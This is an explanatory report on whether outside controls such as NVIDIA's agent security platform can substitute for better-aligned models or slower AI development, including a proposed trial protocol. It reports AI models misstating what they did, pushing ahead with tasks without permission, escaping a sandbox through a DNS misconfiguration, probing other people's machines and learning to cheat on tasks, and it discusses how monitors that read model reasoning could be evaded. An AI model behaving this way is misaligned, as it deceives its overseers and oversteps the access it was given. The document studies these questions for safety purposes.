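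Pye Tait Consulting relied mostly on surveys and didn't use the number of successful attacks as an outcome, because attacks are infrequent and firms are reluctant to disclose them. Firms often couldn't tell from their own experience whether incidents had fallen. Of those using the certificate to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% hadn't, and 57% found it too hard to say.

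### When protection leads to more powerful agents

A firm that feels protected may give its agents more to do and more power to do it. This is called risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of a platform's benefit. Suppose the imagined firm installs a platform that halves the incident rate. Encouraged, it expands from 200 deployments to 500 and lets agents change records they could previously only read, so that each incident costs more:

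| | Before the platform | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 200 | 500 |
| Incidents per deployment-year | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average cost per incident | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Annual cost per deployment | $100 | $80 |
| Total annual cost | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Harm per deployment falls by 20% while total harm doubles. The firm may be happy with this because 500 agents also do far more useful work, but its customers may object if they suffer the additional mistakes and get none of the savings.

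We don't know how strongly firms react this way to agent platforms. The Cyber Essentials survey is weak evidence that certification doesn't make firms complacent. Certified firms rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for firms that had never been certified. But the certified firms may have been more worried before they got the certificate, and their level of worry doesn't show how much power they give their software.

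A trial that assigns only some of a firm's deployments to the platform could completely miss risk compensation. If managers feel safer because half of their agents are on the platform, they may loosen the rules for all of them, and comparing the two halves won't show the change. A trial that assigns whole firms would reveal it, as long as it records each agent's permissions every month and reports total harm per firm as well as harm per deployment.

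### A protocol that a consortium could register

An industry group could run the larger trial if its members agreed on the plan and published it before collecting data. Publishing it first makes it harder to change the definition of success later. The plan below tests one platform, assumes that firms' rates vary with a $k$ of 0.5, and includes three spare firms per arm in case some withdraw.

| Part of the study | What the consortium would register |
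|---|---|
| Question | Does switching on the platform's controls halve serious incidents per deployment-year? |
| Firms | 52 firms with about 200 deployments each, none yet using the platform; agents that could injure someone stay out |
| First three months | Every firm runs the platform in record-only mode to measure its starting rates |
| Assignment | An outside statistician pairs similar firms and draws lots within each pair |
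| Next 12 months | 26 firms switch on blocking; the other 26 stay in record-only mode and keep their usual controls |
| Main outcome | Incidents with a loss above $1,000, a leak of personal data or comparable harm |
| Who judges incidents | A panel that doesn't know which arm the firm is in |
| Other outcomes | Total cost, harm per completed task, total harm per firm, near misses that got past the controls, and false blocks |
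| Planted hazards | 12 a year in each of 20 randomly chosen deployments per firm, the same set in both arms |
| Agents' permissions | Firms may change them as usual and report them every month |
| Safety | The platform stops a short agreed list of irreversible actions in both arms; an independent board reviews the results each quarter and can end the trial |
| Analysis | Firms count in the arm they were assigned to, even if they switch the platform off |
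| Publication | Full results within six months of the end, with no veto for the vendor or the firms |

Running the platform in record-only mode in the comparison arm means that both arms keep the same logs, so better detection can't be mistaken for more harm. But the trial then measures only the benefit of blocking, because any benefit from the records themselves, such as staff learning from past mistakes, would appear in both arms and cancel out. The trial also can't use real incidents to measure the platform's effect on the irreversible actions that it blocks in both arms. Measuring that effect would require planted hazards with decoy databases.

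The consortium would also use the first three months to test the plan's assumptions. The 52 firms would accumulate about 2,600 deployment-years in that time, so they should report about 52 serious incidents if the rate is 0.02 per deployment-year. If they report only 20, the consortium would need to recruit more firms or run the trial longer, and it should publish that change before drawing lots.

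Recruitment would probably be the hardest part. The Open Secure AI Alliance has over 120 members, but only 16% of the organisations in Gravitee's latest survey ran more than 150 agents. Firms would also have to accept that they might spend a year without the platform's blocking, and let outsiders examine their failures. Vendors could help by supplying the software free to both arms, and large customers by asking for the results before they buy.

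A disappointing result would not necessarily ruin a vendor, because what it rules out depends on the size of the uncertainty. If the trial estimated a 10% reduction in incidents, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 35% increase, it would rule out the claimed halving but not a smaller, useful benefit. The published report should give that interval prominently so that neither the vendor nor its competitors can simplify the result to "it works" or "it doesn't".

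A consortium that can't recruit 52 firms could start with the planted hazards at one firm. If it planted one hazard a month in each of 42 deployments, 21 with the platform and 21 without, it could find out within a year whether the platform halves the damage from those hazards.

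## Can controls around an agent take the place of safer models or slower development?

Outside controls can provide much of the protection a company needs when it gives an agent a narrow job, but the evidence of 2026 suggests that they aren't enough alone for a laboratory training the most capable models. NVIDIA launched its platform during a dispute over whether that training should slow down, and The Straits Times described the platform as a way to prevent breaches without curbing development.

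The main parties to the dispute all want controls outside the agent, but they disagree about what else is necessary and whether there is time to build it. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants slower development, is a partner in NVIDIA's platform. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, said the platform "adds another layer of governance and control", according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue and causing new security headaches*.

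### Huang: speed up safety engineering

Jensen Huang treats safety as an engineering problem. "AI's extraordinary potential for society will only be realized if we solve AI safety," he said at the launch, and ITPro quotes him as wanting to "accelerate discovery at the frontier of AI safety". He insists on rigorous testing but doesn't think the problem calls for more regulation or global coordination. Global News' *NVIDIA says its new platform will stop AI agents from going rogue* lists him among those who think each company should make sure its own models are safe for release.

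This argument has considerable merit. Slower training doesn't by itself produce a better sandbox, and companies already run agents that need one. Laboratories also have their own reasons to hold back a bad product. In the week of NVIDIA's launch, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the interview and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as part of the normal course of business.

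But holding back a release doesn't prevent harm that a model causes before release. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A cautious company may also lose ground to a careless one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing its training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

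### Amodei: safer models take time

Dario Amodei used to think that slowing AI development made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second is that agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked targets nobody had assigned to them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

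His second reason is about what the agents were willing to do as well as how they got out. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if laboratories used the time to improve alignment, which means getting models to act as people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for more careful operations, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

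Amodei also asks for several things that no trust layer provides:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has already begun working with some.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
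- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with speed limits, among other measures, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but he considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

The figure of 6 to 12 months reflects a worry rather than a measurement, and it is unclear how much a year would improve safety. Anthropic's position has also changed quickly. In August it said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it said were independent of any safety incident. Some critics think Amodei asks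 for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for much more powerful ones.

### OpenAI: no single layer is enough

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the breach that laboratories "should not rely on sandboxing alone". On 29 September, the day after NVIDIA's launch, OpenAI had proposed that laboratories write safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries.

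The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures that would support the argument. Each could fail in its own way:

| Part of the safety case | Measures OpenAI proposes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Don't reward cheating; track whether models recognise that they are being tested | The model behaves well only in tests |
| Containment | Have models that are still in training attack the sandbox and every service they could touch | The attacks miss a flaw that a later model finds |
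| Monitoring | Watch agents live; call a person and pause the run automatically; keep records that nobody can edit | The monitor misses the danger, or staff dismiss the alert, as they did in June |

Controls around an agent also depend on how its model was trained. Monitors detect misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model could learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning. NVIDIA's Sentry could still watch such a model's actions, but the training mistake would have removed one of the best sources of warning.

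OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal is therefore a plan for producing evidence and doesn't show that any training run is safe.

By December, OpenAI had gone further, with Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They proposed capability thresholds that a company could cross only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Huang's. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced. The proposal would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores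 are hard to compare between laboratories.

### Will the controls hold against better models?

Mike Nicolls, president of SpaceXAI, wants safety to come from "additional controls the agent can't get past". Whether such controls exist depends on how capable the agent is. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" tier for cyber risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a model at that tier can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own. Sandboxes are hardened systems, so such a model might be able to break out of one.

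OpenAI spent part of that month strengthening its own controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release.

Even so, a research model in training got past the network restrictions on 20 September. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it gained limited internet access through a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that looks up the addresses behind internet names. It then queried a public chatbot. Digital Trends reported that on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days.

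This episode is evidence against relying on containment alone, but the monitoring did much better than it had in the summer. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

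In September, eighteen minutes was soon enough. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke in. Better agents might need far less time to break in, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

A simple calculation shows why the pace of development matters even to someone who cares only about containment. Suppose a laboratory runs 50,000 agents, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one escapes is

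$$1-(1-0.00001)^{50{,}000} \approx 39\%$$

If the next model is ten times as likely to find a way out, the chance rises above 99%. To get back to 39%, the laboratory would have to make escape ten times harder before that model arrives. It could do this by working faster, as Huang suggests, or by allowing more time between models, as Amodei suggests. The calculation does not account for agents' ability to share what they find, which could turn one discovery into hundreds of escapes.

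Defenders also benefit from better models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and it already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. Publishing how often they succeed would help settle the dispute, especially if outsiders ran the tests. Each new model could get the same number of attempts against the best sandbox available at the time. Amodei's case for extra time would be weaker if escapes became rarer over several generations without a slowdown. If they became more common despite the repairs, Huang would need to explain how engineering will catch up. OpenAI's approach also depends on what share of escapes monitors and staff stop before harm occurs.

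### Can people write policies for open-ended work?

Even a sandbox that no agent can escape needs a good policy for what the agent may do inside it. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA claims that developers can use OpenShell to prove that an agent's permissions cover its job and nothing else, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), but somebody still has to know what the job requires. In the same article, Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" but asked what a good policy would be. He said that giving an agent the minimum access it needs is "tricky and non-trivial". He wants AI companies to keep working on alignment while others build protection for when a model misbehaves.

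The broader an agent's task, the harder it is to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. A retailer can list what its support agent needs in order to answer tickets. But if it asks an agent to find out why returns rose last month and fix the cause, the agent might need sales records, emails from suppliers and permission to edit the website. An agent with all of this access could do a great deal of damage, but a narrower policy might stop it from finding the cause.

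*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the persistence of a model trained for long tasks gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and added safeguards. When it replayed cases, it found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the remaining ones to be of low severity.

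In one of the misses, a model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring the same employee's other live machines. It also tried, without success, to get into colleagues' machines. A rule can separate one employee's machines from another's, but a rule for which of an employee's own machines an agent has good reason to enter is much harder to write, because that depends on what the employee wanted.

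Better alignment would help most here, because a model that understands and respects the limits of its task needs fewer rules. GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at this. A strict policy could have kept it from using unapproved tools, but wouldn't by itself have corrected its false accounts of what it had done.

To find the limits of written policies, testers could have people write them from job descriptions alone, for tasks lasting from an hour to several weeks, then measure how much harm the policies miss and how often they block legitimate actions. If both rates stayed low even for the longest tasks, the case for Huang's approach would be much stronger. If both rose steadily with task length, better enforcement software wouldn't solve the problem, and companies would need better-aligned models or would have to keep agents to narrower jobs. Amodei's argument for more time would then be stronger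 if alignment improved too slowly to compensate for the policies' errors.

### Training a model and deploying one

Boitano also claims that the added layer of protection will let the industry "test even the most advanced AI systems safely", but he would not comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic plan to use it to monitor their training runs. Evidence from one setting may not apply to the other.

In some ways a laboratory has an easier job than the retailer. While a model is in training, OpenAI can cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Once employees use the model for practical work, they may give it access to the internet, their Slack messages and internal code, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. The retailer is in this position from the start, because its agent has to pay refunds and can't be isolated in the same way.

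However, the laboratory's model may be more capable and less well aligned than anything the retailer can buy, and training can make its alignment worse. If an agent is rewarded for cheating on a task, it becomes more likely to cheat again. A sandbox may prevent damage during the run, but it doesn't remove the habit, and customers could later receive a model that has it. This is why the Free Press Journal's objection that "containment is not alignment" matters in practice.

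The retailer can't slow down OpenAI, so it doesn't have to choose between controls and slower development. It can limit what its agent may do, choose a better-behaved model, and keep its current model until a new one passes its tests. Slower development would give it more time to run those tests.

A laboratory could measure how much outside controls make up for bad training by training two copies of a small model on tasks that offer chances to cheat, rewarding cheating in one copy and penalising it in the other. Outsiders would then run both as support agents, with and without the same platform. If the platform brought both copies down to the same low rate of harm, that would be good evidence for Huang's approach, at least for models of that size. If the copy that had learned to cheat still did more harm within its permissions, OpenAI would be right to insist on alignment training as well.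 The laboratory could also record how long it takes to train the cheating out again, which would give Amodei a first measurement of how much time the work needs.
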